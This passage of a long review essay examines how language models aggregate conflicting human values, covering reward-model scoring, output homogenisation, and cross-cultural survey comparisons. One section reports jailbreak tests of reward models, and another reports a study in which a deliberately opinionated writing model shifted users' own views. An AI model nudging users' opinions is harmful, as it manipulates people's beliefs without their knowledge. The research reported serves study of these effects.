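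−0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q).

The penalty is lowest, at about 0.67, when q is 0.6. If the model leans further towards the more common answer, with q at 0.9, the penalty rises to about 0.98. The best predictor therefore matches the proportions in the text. Favouring the majority answer more than the text does, or inventing a position halfway between yes and no, would not lower the penalty.

When the text comes from several communities, the best prediction is

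P(answer | context) = the sum, over all communities, of P(community | context) × P(answer | community, context).

Adding up how often each community gives the answer, weighted by its share of the passages that begin in this way, produces a mixture. A model that predicts well enough behaves as though it had a list of communities, even if it contains no such list.

If a passage opens by naming Hill, Hill's share is 1 and only Hill's answers follow. If the passage names nobody and the two communities wrote equal amounts, the first answer is "yes" half the time. That answer becomes part of the context, and since only Hill ever says yes, the model then predicts yes to the other two questions as well. A conversation that covers all three claims therefore ends with all of Hill's answers half the time and all of Plain's the other half.

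Members of real communities disagree with one another, so a single answer is weaker evidence of which community a speaker belongs to. Suppose nine in ten members of Hill accept each claim, and one in ten members of Plain do. A first yes raises the probability that the speaker is from Hill from 50% to 90%, and the probability of a second yes from 50% to 82%. After two yeses, the probability that the speaker is from Hill is about 99%.

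The result changes if three users each ask one question in a separate conversation, because no answer can then affect the next. If each community is again unanimous, all eight combinations of answers are equally likely. Only two of them are Hill's or Plain's, so three quarters of the time no one holds the resulting set of answers. Half of the eight combinations violate the principle that links the three claims.

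Developers can also make a model give its most likely answer every time instead of drawing one at random. If Hill wrote 51% of the text and Plain 49%, the model gives Hill's answer to every question. It has still learned Plain's views, and it would give them if the user named Plain.

With Hill, Coast and River in equal shares, the model's most likely answers in separate conversations are yes to the duty and scope claims and no to the spouse claim. This is the same contradictory majority view that the three communities produced by voting. A model can therefore learn three consistent value systems perfectly and still contradict itself across conversations, though it would not within a single one. Once it has accepted the duty claim, only Hill and Coast remain possible, and its answer on scope determines its answer on the spouse claim.

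In this account, a community's share is its share of the text, so a community that writes a great deal counts for more than one that passes on its values by word of mouth. Real models also only approximate the best predictor. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) gives some support for the approximation by proving that a model close enough to the best predictor can't be arbitrarily wrong about how varied its answers should be.

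### One score for raters who disagree

Preference tuning usually starts with a reward model, a program that gives every answer a single score. Developers fit the scores to raters' comparisons with a formula called the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer a to answer b is

e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)),

where r is the score. The formula treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around one shared scale, much as Quetelet treated the soldiers' chests as errors around a single type.

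*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when raters hold different values, the scores rank answers by their Borda count, the average probability that a rater prefers the answer to another one on the list. This gives the same order as awarding points by position in each rater's ranking. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short version of the proof. When the fit is as good as possible, the average win rate that the scores predict for each answer equals its actual win rate, since otherwise changing the score would improve the fit. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank answers in order of their actual win rates. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

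Suppose a user writes that her parents have chosen a husband for her, and raters compare four replies. The replies suggest that she accept him, refuse him, ask for a year's delay, or reflect, since only she can decide. Raters from Hill, who make up 55%, rank the replies from best to worst as accept, reflect, delay, refuse. Raters from River, the other 45%, rank them refuse, reflect, delay, accept. The table shows the percentage of raters who prefer each row's reply to each column's.

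| Reply | Over accept | Over reflect | Over delay | Over refuse | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | – | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Reflect | 45 | – | 100 | 55 | 67 |
| Delay | 45 | 0 | – | 55 | 33 |
| Refuse | 45 | 45 | 45 | – | 45 |

Reflect gets the highest score, although no rater ranks it first. Accept comes second, although it beats each of the others head to head. This is a known fault of the Borda count, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists it among the ways that tuning can fail. Halpern and colleagues explain that the rule rewards broad acceptability over strong support, and they repeat the old criticism that it favours bland options. The criticism seems fair when a chatbot responds to a request for advice by suggesting that the user consider all sides. But a defender could reply that accept is the worst outcome for 45% of raters, while reflect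 is everyone's second choice.

Reflect wins only because delay is on the list. If delay is removed, accept averages 55% and reflect 50%, so including a reply that nobody much wants changes which of the other two scores higher. Arrow's theorem does not apply directly here, as *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) acknowledges, because it concerns rankings and tuning fits continuous scores. But the Borda count in elections has the same failure of independence.

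In tuning, raters usually choose among replies written by a language model, so the range of those replies limits the preferences they can express. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* found that a set of four replies from a model included at least one expressing traditional values only 15% of the time on average. For survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, the figure was 30%. Raters who wanted a traditional reply mostly had none to choose, and standard tuning methods then failed to teach models such preferences, even from a dataset designed to be diverse. When the researchers asked a model to write four replies together that "represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values, and tuning worked much better.

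Models also tend to write the same reply several times in slightly different words, and these near-copies can change the scores of other replies. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to replies that are close to many others, but someone has to decide when two replies count as close.

How developers record disagreement also affects the result. Many keep only the majority's verdict on each pair and discard the rest as noise. This ranks replies by how many head-to-head contests they win, which is called the Copeland rule. Accept wins three contests, reflect two, delay one and refuse none, so Hill's favourite replaces the compromise. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that tuning also follows pairwise majorities when a single rater labels each pair. But that rater may be in the minority, so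 the recorded winner may not be the reply most people prefer.

A reward model has to score replies it has never seen, so it relies on features that replies share and applies the same weights to every reply. Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Ge and colleagues that, in a simple model of this kind, the best overall fit can rank one reply below another even when every rater prefers the first. Ranking that pair correctly would reduce accuracy too much on other pairs that depend on the same weights. This is a worst case, and the proof doesn't show how often it happens in practice.

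### What comparisons leave out

A comparison records which reply a rater prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to American colleges. Its raters compare replies that mention the Pell Grant, a federal grant for students from poor families, with replies that don't. Suppose 80% of raters are well off and find the information a nuisance, which they value at −1 point, while the other 20% value it at 10 points. The average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, so the chatbot should mention the grant. But 80% of the raters prefer replies without it, so tuning teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

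This limit comes from the data, so a better formula can't fully remove it. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method that uses only such comparisons can always recover the ranking by average strength of preference. Asking each rater for more information helps. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain conditions, two comparisons from each rater instead of one are enough to identify the types of rater and how common each is.

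In the same paper, Siththaranjan and colleagues tested what happens when one score has to serve two standards. They used a public dataset in which some raters had picked the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. They trained three reward models, one on each half of the data and one on both, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are trick prompts designed to extract harmful replies.

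| Training data | Jailbreak prompts on which the harmful reply scored higher | Agreement with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model falls between the other two on both measures, as an average would. It also scores a harmful reply above a safe one a quarter of the time, which raters asked to avoid harm would probably not endorse. Siththaranjan and colleagues then had the model estimate a spread of possible scores for each reply and judged it by the low end, which penalises replies that do well on only one standard. The best version of this method lowered the jailbreak rate to 13.4%, with helpfulness at 66.2%. Keeping the two standards separate for longer therefore worked better than merging them at the start.

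### How a small lead becomes near-unanimity

Once the replies have scores, training makes the model more likely to give those that score well. In the standard formula, the new probability of a reply is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(β × score), where β sets how strongly the scores affect the probabilities.

Suppose accept and refuse are the only two replies, the untuned model gives each half the time, and 55% of raters prefer accept. The gap between the two replies' scores is then ln(55/45), about 0.2. With β at 1, the tuned model gives accept 55% of the time, matching the share of raters who prefer it. It gives accept 88% of the time with β at 10 and 98% with β at 20. With no restraint, according to *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025), the procedure always gives the reply with the highest Borda count.

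Some alternatives avoid turning comparisons into scores. One, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a mix of replies that no other mix would beat in head-to-head comparisons. If raters' preferences among loyalty, honesty and mercy run in the circle that Hill, River and Coast produced, the best mix favors each value a third of the time. The method preserves disagreement only when no reply wins outright. In the marriage example, "accept" beats everything else by 55 to 45, so the method would give "accept" every time, and River's 45% would never get the reply they prefer.

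### How alike are models' answers?

Preference tuning should therefore make answers more alike. One model may repeat itself, or different models may resemble one another, and either can happen without the other. If one developer's model always answers as Hill, another's as River and a third's as Coast, each model repeats itself but the three differ. If every model gives the three communities' answers equally often, no model repeats itself, yet nobody could tell the models apart.

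Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested for both kinds of sameness. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot, such as a request for a motto. For the main experiment, they chose 100 of these and gave each one 50 times to each of 25 models. They compared the replies using software that turns each text into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are, where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, a single model's 50 replies had an average similarity above 0.8. Replies from different models were almost as close, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. Two models from the same company gave the same motto, word for word, for a page about success and wealth.

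In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) accept much of Jiang and colleagues' data but not their conclusion. Jiang and colleagues had compared their figures with the similarity of replies to unrelated requests, which is very low. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared replies to the same request that expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs had a similarity score above 0.8 because both replies addressed the same subject in the same format. Jiang and colleagues' figure was two to three times as high, so some convergence remains, but less than their comparison suggested.

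We don't know how varied people's replies would be. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 replies from models asked for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% compared it to a river. People have described time as a river since Heraclitus, so the models could be faithfully repeating a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human replies, but abandoned the comparison with people because they suspected that a language model had written most of them.

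They also found that rewording a request helps. When they asked the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, the most common idea's share of the replies they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of different ideas did not clearly rise.

Metaphors and mottos reveal little about values, and a similarity score doesn't show whether models' answers converge on the middle of human opinion or on one side of it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* can, because it puts people and models on the same scales. The researchers showed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India a selection of 60 everyday requests. For each request, people chose among an unlabelled default reply from a model and three prepared replies, one balanced and two that leaned in opposite directions on a value scale.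 The researchers then had 21 models write their own replies, and another model judged which way each reply leaned.

On the two scales of the World Values Survey's map, people's scores centred on "balanced", with many people on every side, so an average of their preferences would have landed in the middle. But when writing in English, all 21 models scored almost entirely on the secular-rational and self-expression side, where only 41% of people scored. The models had narrowed towards a favoured view rather than averaging people's values.

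The comparison is imperfect because people chose from prepared replies while the models wrote their own. The judging model's labels also matched the researchers' on 80% to 91% of the prepared replies, depending on language and scale. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models moved the other way in Hindi. But these problems are unlikely to explain why 21 models all fell on the same side in English.

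### Before and after tuning

To find out when the narrowing happens, researchers compare versions of one model from different stages of training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, did this with Olmo 3, whose developers release each intermediate version. The researchers generated 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Olmo 3's developers had tuned the same pretrained model in two main ways, producing versions called Think and Instruct. Think first learned from step-by-step solutions written by two other models, and Instruct then learned from a broader set of sources. The table gives the average change at each stage, as a percentage of the pretrained model's diversity.

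| Version | Imitating examples | Preference tuning | Practice on tasks with checkable answers | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

In both versions the largest loss came from imitating examples, before preference tuning began. The Borda count can't explain that loss, because raters hadn't compared any answers yet. The breadth of the examples seems to matter more than the method, since both versions went through the same kinds of training. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) also found that answers were already much alike after this stage. Under certain prompts, pretrained models converged on similar answers too, which suggests that tuning partly brings out an existing tendency.

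Less variety is sometimes an improvement, because some of the answers that disappear are wrong. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the loss in variety remained on one set of programming problems and 83% remained on a test of following precise instructions. Questions about values have no answer key, so nobody can make this correction for them.

Think's loss was especially steep on a set of conversations about contested values, where diversity fell by 78%. Its 16 answers still conflicted more often than they agreed, according to a program that checks whether two texts contradict each other. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether this reflected several viewpoints or plain incoherence. Either is possible, since answers drawn separately from a mixture of consistent value systems contradict one another, just as Hill's answers contradict Plain's. Telling which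 it was would require asking connected questions in a single conversation. Instruct's answers no longer conflicted in this way, which suggests that its positions had converged along with its wording.

Training can avoid this loss. Sorensen tuned models on more than 40 datasets, chosen because their tasks have many valid answers or answers that depend on who is responding. The models followed instructions better and kept more of the variety in human answers.

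A model that always gives one view by default may still be able to give others on request. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) studied how tuning affects both the default view and the ability to give others. They trained copies of three models, each towards one side of a cultural divide such as individualism or collectivism, using everyday dilemmas with two possible actions. They then tested the copies on new dilemmas, some about subjects not covered in training. Copies that learned from examples soon chose the trained side on nearly every new question. With more training, they also became worse at choosing the other side when the prompt explicitly told them to.

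When the copies failed, it was mostly because they could no longer tell which of the two answers expressed the requested view. They seldom recognised the requested answer and withheld it. Further training on that recognition task alone restored much of the ability and left the default answers mostly unchanged. The experiment was deliberately one-sided, and Dierking and colleagues do not present it as representative of commercial models, whose tuning combines many aims. It does show that pushing a model towards one view can damage its grasp of the other views it started with.

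Dierking and colleagues also tested a method that raises a model's scores while keeping the views it expresses close to target shares. In their experiments, it improved the scores on one value scale and moved the mix of views on another closer to its target. The developer has to choose the target shares, which could be based on the number of people who hold each view, the number of communities, or some other rule.

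## Do language models' answers match any human community?

A developer who tunes a model towards a chosen mix of views still has to check how the finished model answers. Researchers usually give the model a questionnaire that people in many countries have already answered, then look for the country whose answers are closest. Some record the model's default answers, while others ask it to answer as someone from a named country, which tests how well it portrays that country. A model could portray many countries accurately even if its default answers match none of them.

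Researchers have variously reported that language models' default answers are close to the average of countries' answers, close to those of one dominant country, or far from those of every country. The results differ partly because the researchers measured different things.

### Twenty countries near the middle

In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) had ten models, five from American companies and five from Chinese ones, play an average person from each of 20 countries. The models answered Hofstede's 24-question survey, which gives scores from 0 to 100 for six traits, including individualism and power distance (how much people accept inequalities of power). Each model took the survey three times for every country in each of 20 languages.

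The countries' real scores differ widely, but the scores the models gave them were close together, near the middle of almost every scale. Sukiennik and colleagues describe this as a moderate "global average" culture. India came out as the best-portrayed country on the simplest measure, the gap between a country's real scores and the models' answers. But India's real scores are close to the average of the 20 countries, so a model that gave the same middling answers for every country would also seem to portray India well.

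To correct for this, Sukiennik and colleagues use a deviation ratio:

deviation ratio = (average gap between the country's real scores and the average of all countries' real scores) ÷ (average gap between the country's real scores and the models' answers).

Suppose the average of all countries on some scale is 50, one country scores 52, another scores 80, and a model answers 50 for both. Its error is 2 for the first country and 30 for the second, although it has shown no knowledge of either. The ratio divides the global average's error by the model's error, so it is 1 for both countries. A ratio above 1 means that the model did better than the global average, and a ratio below 1 means that it did worse.

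Only five of the 20 countries had a ratio above 1: the United States at 1.99, Germany at 1.13, Japan at 1.03, and India and Spain at 1.02. For the other 15, of which Bangladesh was lowest at 0.59, the true average of the 20 countries would have been a better guess than the models' answers. The models therefore did not converge on the countries' centroid. Sukiennik and colleagues note that they converged close to the middle of the possible range on every dimension. If every country rated honesty at 9 out of 10, for example, the centroid would be 9, and a model that answered 5 would be in the middle of the scale but far from every country.

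Under Hofstede's formulas, a model can get middling scores by giving noncommittal answers, without averaging any traditions. Each score is a weighted sum of the differences between the average answers to certain pairs of questions, plus a constant that moves the result into range. A model that always chose "of moderate importance" would have differences of zero, and so, on average, would a model that chose at random. Either model's scores would then equal the constants, whichever country it was simulating.

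### Why random answers can look like a particular group

Older models often answered almost at random. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) asked 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a yearly United States Census Bureau questionnaire about plain facts such as a person's sex and health insurance. They recorded the probability that each model gave to each answer.

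The models, especially the small ones, tended to choose whichever answer was labeled A. To cancel out this bias, the researchers shuffled the answers and averaged the results. The pretrained models then gave every answer about the same probability, whatever the question. Instruction tuning made the probabilities vary more but did not bring most models closer to the census. Even GPT-4's answers were closer to the census figures than to an even split on only six of the 25 questions.

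A model that picks answers at random will resemble some groups more than others. If one group divides 55 to 45 on a yes-or-no question and another divides 90 to 10, the model will look more like the first, though it has learned nothing about either. Entropy measures how evenly a group's answers are spread. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that every model seemed to match the groups with the highest entropy best. The same pattern appeared in opinion surveys of 60 national populations, including the World Values Survey.

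Their result casts doubt on an earlier conclusion that pretrained models mostly reflect the opinions of Americans who are poor, politically moderate, and Protestant or Catholic. Among the income, political and religious groups compared in that survey, these groups gave the answers closest to random. Similarly, a ranking of countries by their closeness to a model may instead reflect how much their citizens disagree with one another. According to *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), the results of such tests can also change with the wording of the prompt, which makes them less reliable.

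### The pull towards the United States

In 2023, Atari and colleagues made an early version of the case that one culture dominates language models' answers. They put World Values Survey questions to a GPT model many times without naming a country, and its answers came closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay. The resemblance weakened as countries' cultural distance from the United States grew, with a correlation of −0.70. Uruguayans almost certainly did not write a large share of the model's training text, so a close match with a country's answers does not show that a model learned its values from that country.

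Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, collected 50 sets of default answers to Hofstede's survey from each of eight models. They compared these with the scores of six countries by adding up the gaps on the survey's six dimensions. Five models were closest to the United States, including DeepSeek-V3.1, with a total gap of 52 points, and GPT-5, with 87. But Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 were closest to Iran, with gaps of 68 and 89, and Mistral Large was close to none of the six. The comparison included only six countries, so another might have been closer. Moderate answers also tend to be close to whichever of the six has the most moderate scores.

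The models' lean toward American answers was clearer when Luther and Brown asked them to answer as French people. All eight models' answers were then closer to the United States' scores than to France's, by an average of 72 points. The developer's nationality mattered little. The two DeepSeek models, made by a Chinese company, gave default answers further from China's scores than those of any other model tested, with an average gap of more than 40 points per dimension. Sukiennik and colleagues also found that Chinese models portrayed the United States better than American models did.

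One possible explanation is the supply of text. In Sukiennik and colleagues' data, countries whose main language is common on the web had higher deviation ratios. But the United States is far above the other 19 countries on both measures, so the correlation depends heavily on it.

Other studies find a lean towards Western values that is not specifically American. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) put 63 questions from Hofstede's survey and the World Values Survey to ten models in 11 languages, with and without instructions to answer from a particular country's perspective. The models, whatever their origin, leaned towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. Naming a country moved the answers towards that country's values more than translating the question did, but neither removed the lean. Doing both worked no better than naming the country in English.

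The wording of the prompt also matters. It can name a country as the user's home, as the identity the model should adopt, or as the place whose answers the model should predict. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) tested four recent models on 101 questions, comparing these three approaches with a prompt that only used the country's language. Naming the country often changed the answers substantially, but not always towards those that people there had given.

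Rankings of which country a model most resembles also depend on small differences. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) measured the share of people in each country who favour a given position on each topic, and found that most pairs of countries correlate between 0.7 and 0.95. If countries are that similar, a model that resembles one will resemble many, and answers to a few questions can determine which country ranks first.

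### Four models and ninety societies

Eriksson and colleagues avoided the problem of having few countries by using their survey of everyday norms in 90 societies. They asked four models to estimate the average rating, from −2.5 to 2.5, that people in each society would give each of the survey's 150 combinations of behaviour and situation. GPT-5, which they tested first, understated the differences between societies. They then preregistered the prediction that other models would do the same, and confirmed it with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

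Compression is a model's portrayal of differences between societies as smaller than surveys find them. For each combination of behavior and situation, such as flirting at a job interview, the researchers divided the standard deviation of a model's 90 estimates by the standard deviation of the 90 survey averages. The first column of figures in the table gives the mean of these ratios. The second shows how well the model's estimates tracked which societies were stricter and which more permissive, with 1 being perfect. The last two columns concern default answers.

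| Model | Size of differences, as a share of the survey's | Correlation with the survey across societies | Gap between default answers and the model's portrayal of the United States | Gap between default answers and the mean of its 90 portrayals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.23 |

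In all four models' answers, the differences between societies were less than half the size measured in the survey. Sampling error exaggerates the survey's differences, but even after removing it, the models' differences were only 47% to 54% as large. For two societies 0.9 points apart in the survey, roughly the gap between Ethiopia and Sweden, a model with typical compression would show a gap of about 0.4 points.

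The models were not cautious when they compared behaviours within one society, where they spread their ratings a third to a half more widely than people did. They also ranked the behaviours in nearly the right order, with average correlations between 0.83 and 0.87, which random answers could not achieve. The estimates distinguish good manners from bad well, but they capture differences in manners between countries poorly.

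Even a careful guesser would understate the differences between countries somewhat. Someone who cannot tell which countries are strict should guess close to the world average for all of them, because guesses further from it would usually be less accurate. To minimize squared error, the spread of the guesses should equal the true spread multiplied by the correlation between guesses and truth. GPT-5's correlation was 0.27, so its guesses should have had about 27% of the true spread, but they had 49%. This calculation is rough because both figures are averages over 150 combinations, but it suggests that the societies the models describe differ less than real ones do and more than the models' accuracy can support. Scaling up the estimates to match the true spread, without making them correlate better with the truth, would increase the errors.

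The models' accuracy depended on the behaviour. GPT-5's estimates correlated with the survey at 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but at only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The models were most accurate for behaviours that people objected to as vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may discuss cultural differences over vulgarity more openly in writing, but seldom write down where it is acceptable to read a newspaper. Much of a tradition may consist of such unwritten norms, which its members learn by watching one another.

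Prompting the models in a society's own survey language made their answers differ more between societies, removing between 22% and 69% of the shortfall in the 16 societies tested. But the added differences did not consistently match the real ones. Algeria and Saudi Arabia allowed a clean test because people in both countries had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the four models reproduced the difference between the two countries, whether prompted in English or in Arabic.

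The researchers obtained default answers by asking each model for the same 150 ratings without naming a society. Three models' defaults were closest to their own portrayals of the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's defaults were closest to its portrayal of Australia, followed by the United States, with Canada, New Zealand and Britain also among the closest. For every model, the mean of all 90 portrayals was further from its defaults than the closest portrayal was.

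These gaps are small for a scale five points wide, but so are all the distances between a model's portrayals, because of compression. A single society's portrayal typically lies 0.19 to 0.23 points from the mean of all 90. The default answers of three of the models were also in that range, and GPT-5.4's were even further out. The United States was not close to the middle either, coming between 40th and 81st when the researchers ranked the 90 portrayals by how close each was to the average of the others.

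The models' default answers matched the answers they attributed to Americans, but did not match actual Americans' answers particularly well. When Eriksson and colleagues ranked the real survey results by their distance from each model's default answers, the United States came between 4th and 24th out of 90, which is close, though several other societies were closer. The models also tended to rate behaviour as less acceptable than people did, which may have moved their defaults towards those of stricter societies. The survey's respondents were mostly students, so the ranking might change with a representative sample of Americans.

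### A different neighbour on each topic

A model's overall closeness to one country can hide large differences between topics. Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?*, tested whether models could replace human respondents in surveys. On each topic, a model's answers were strongly skewed and varied little. The direction of the skew changed at random from topic to topic, so the answers resembled one part of society on one question and another part on the next, a pattern they call "machine bias".

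Machine bias could give a model a set of answers that nobody holds, even though some people hold each individual answer. Similarly, the 13 voters elected a combination that none of them had chosen, but a majority had supported each part of it. With a random skew, a model may give an answer that only a small minority would give.

Motoki and colleagues (2025) also found that ChatGPT's values differed from those of the average American, and that the degree and direction of its political skew varied by theme. This fits Eriksson and colleagues' finding that American norms are not the closest match to the models' defaults. It also limits how well a single label such as "Western" or "left-leaning" describes a model.

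A more radical claim is that models' answers belong to no human culture. *Cultura Ignota*, presented at a conference in August 2026, is about the feelings people attach to words. People in every culture can rate words by how good or bad, powerful or weak, and lively or still they seem, but the ratings differ between cultures. The study compared five chatbots' ratings with ratings that people in North America, Asia, Africa and Europe gave between 1980 and 2015, and found the chatbots distinct from all of them. So far it is only an abstract, which gives no figures. Human cultures also differ from one another, so the claim needs evidence that the chatbots are further from the closest human culture than human cultures usually are from the ones closest to them. The most recent human ratings are also more than ten years older than the chatbots'.

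### The right answers with too much agreement

Comparing averages does not show whether a model reproduces how much people agree. Anthropologists developed cultural consensus theory in the 1980s to measure agreement. For example, an anthropologist may want to learn which plants a village uses as medicine, without knowing the correct answers in advance. Two villagers who know the local remedies well will mostly give the same answers, while two who know little will agree only by chance. The anthropologist can therefore use the pattern of agreement to estimate both the village's answers and who knows them best.

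The calculation measures how strongly each pair of people's answers correlate, then finds the single pattern that accounts for as much of this agreement as possible. Each person gets a "competence" score for how closely their answers follow the pattern. The consensus answer to each question is an average that gives more weight to people with higher scores. The more of the variation the pattern explains, the stronger the consensus.

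Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, applied this method to the World Values Survey in ten countries, five ethnically diverse and five much less so. They asked ten models each question in six wordings, naming the country each time, which gave 60 artificial respondents per country. They then calculated one consensus for the people and one for the models on each of 12 subjects. In the table, the left figure in each pair is for the diverse countries.

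| Subject | Questions on which the two consensus answers match | Models' strength of consensus minus people's, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 80% / 88% | +23 / +12 |
| Religion | 100% / 80% | +17 / +18 |
| Science and technology | 36% / 48% | +20 / +15 |
| Economy | 28% / 32% | +14 / +8 |
| Well-being | 44% / 36% | −3 / −31 |

On corruption and religion, the models mostly gave the country's consensus answers but agreed with one another more than its citizens did. On science and the economy, the models also agreed more than people did, but mostly on answers that differed from the consensus. On well-being, people in the less diverse countries agreed much more strongly than the models. Comparing only averages would have counted the results on corruption and religion as successes and missed the exaggerated agreement.

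Pothugunta and Lalor interpret the exaggerated agreement as a sign of homogenization, the narrowing of varied opinions towards a few common ones. The evidence is weaker than it looks because their artificial respondents were not independent. Five of the ten models belong to the Qwen family, and each model answered the same question six times in different words. Such a group would probably agree more than strangers do, even if each model had learned a country's disagreements correctly. The well-being questions are also an odd test because they ask whether the respondent's family has lately gone without food, medicine or shelter, which is a matter of experience rather than values.

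A competence score measures only how close a model's answers are to a country's common pattern, so a high score does not show that the model understands the country. Some models scored higher than the average citizen on subjects such as economic values, but an outsider who memorised the most usual answers would also beat most citizens, because each citizen departs from the pattern somewhere. The centroid has the same advantage when it is closer to people than they are to one another. The method also assumes that a group has a single pattern, so it would poorly describe a country split into two camps, though Pothugunta and Lalor note that it reveals a lack of consensus when answers diverge widely.

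Averages can also miss constraint, Converse's word for how well one opinion predicts another. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) compares how answers are linked in models and in human respondents. A model can closely match people's answers to each question without reproducing the links between them. Its answers would then resemble a blend of value systems more than a mixture.

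### How the findings fit together

Several of these disagreements arise because the researchers measured different things. Sukiennik and colleagues found that models' answers fell near the middle when the models were asked to answer as people from other countries. Most of the evidence of an American lean comes from models' default answers. Eriksson and colleagues measured both kinds of answer in the same models. The models' portrayals of different countries were clustered together, and their default answers lay to one side of the cluster, near their portrayal of the United States. A model can therefore understate the differences between countries and also lean American by default.

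A mix of neutral and progressive answers can better explain which country a model's answers most resemble. The models in *LLMs and Cultural Values* gave fairly neutral answers on most topics but progressive ones on some, such as social tolerance. Palikot and colleagues found that countries differ most on questions about sexuality and religion, so these questions have the most influence on which country comes out nearest.

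In an invented example, two countries answer ten questions on a scale from 0 to 10. On the two questions about tolerance, the liberal country scores 9 and the traditional one 2. On the other eight, the liberal country scores 7 and the traditional one 6.5. A model scores 9 on the tolerance questions and 5 on the rest. Its squared distance is 8 × 4 = 32 to the liberal country and 8 × 2.25 + 2 × 49 = 116 to the traditional one. The model is much closer to the liberal country overall, although it is closer to the traditional one on eight of the ten questions.

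Depending on which questions they asked, researchers could describe this model as neutral, Western, or inconsistent from topic to topic, and each description would be partly right. But its answers would not be an average of the two countries' answers, because it scores 5 on a question where the countries score 7 and 6.5. Neither country holds the model's combination of answers, though some person might, since the answers don't contradict each other.

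The example cannot explain why GPT-4's default answers were near Iran's and GPT-5's near America's, or why Boelaert and colleagues found a skew that seemed random when others found a consistent lean. The studies used models of different ages and questionnaires on different subjects. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' results give a reason to trust the newer studies more, at least where the models' answers clearly depend on the question. For the recent models in Eriksson and colleagues' study, the best-supported description is that their default answers lean American, although real Americans are not their closest match.

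### Could people come to hold a model's values?

The comparisons so far treat human communities as fixed, but people who use a model may become more like it. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested this with 118 people from India and the United States, who wrote about subjects rooted in their own culture, such as a favourite food or festival. Some wrote unaided, and others used software that suggested how to continue their sentences. The suggestions made the Indian participants' writing more like the Americans' in both style and content. They also saved the Americans more effort than the Indians, as one would expect if the suggestions fitted American habits better.

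A writer can accept a model's suggestion without adopting the value it expresses. An Indian writer who lets the software finish a sentence about Diwali may describe the festival differently but think about it as she did before. Jakesch and colleagues came closer to testing beliefs in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). About 1,500 participants wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society, some of them with a model set up to favour one side. Those who used the model argued for its side more often, and in a survey afterwards their own opinions had shifted the same way.

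Both experiments were short, and Jakesch and colleagues chose a question on which many people have no settled view. A shift of opinion about social media, measured minutes after writing, is weak evidence about whether a Hill family would change its mind about obedience. To hold a model's values as a tradition, people would have to keep them when the software is switched off, use them to judge one another's conduct and teach them to their children. Nobody has yet shown this. It would take years to observe, and films, schools and migration would also spread values among the same people during that time.

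If people's values did shift towards those of language models, the usual comparisons would not reveal it. A shrinking gap between a model's answers and those of Indians could mean that developers had improved the model's portrayal of India, or that Indians had moved towards the model. Likewise, models would seem to compress the differences between societies less if the societies themselves became more alike. Researchers would need to compare new surveys with ones from before chatbots were common. The seventh round of the World Values Survey can serve as a baseline because it ended in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared.

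## Why might a composite be more or less stable than a living tradition?

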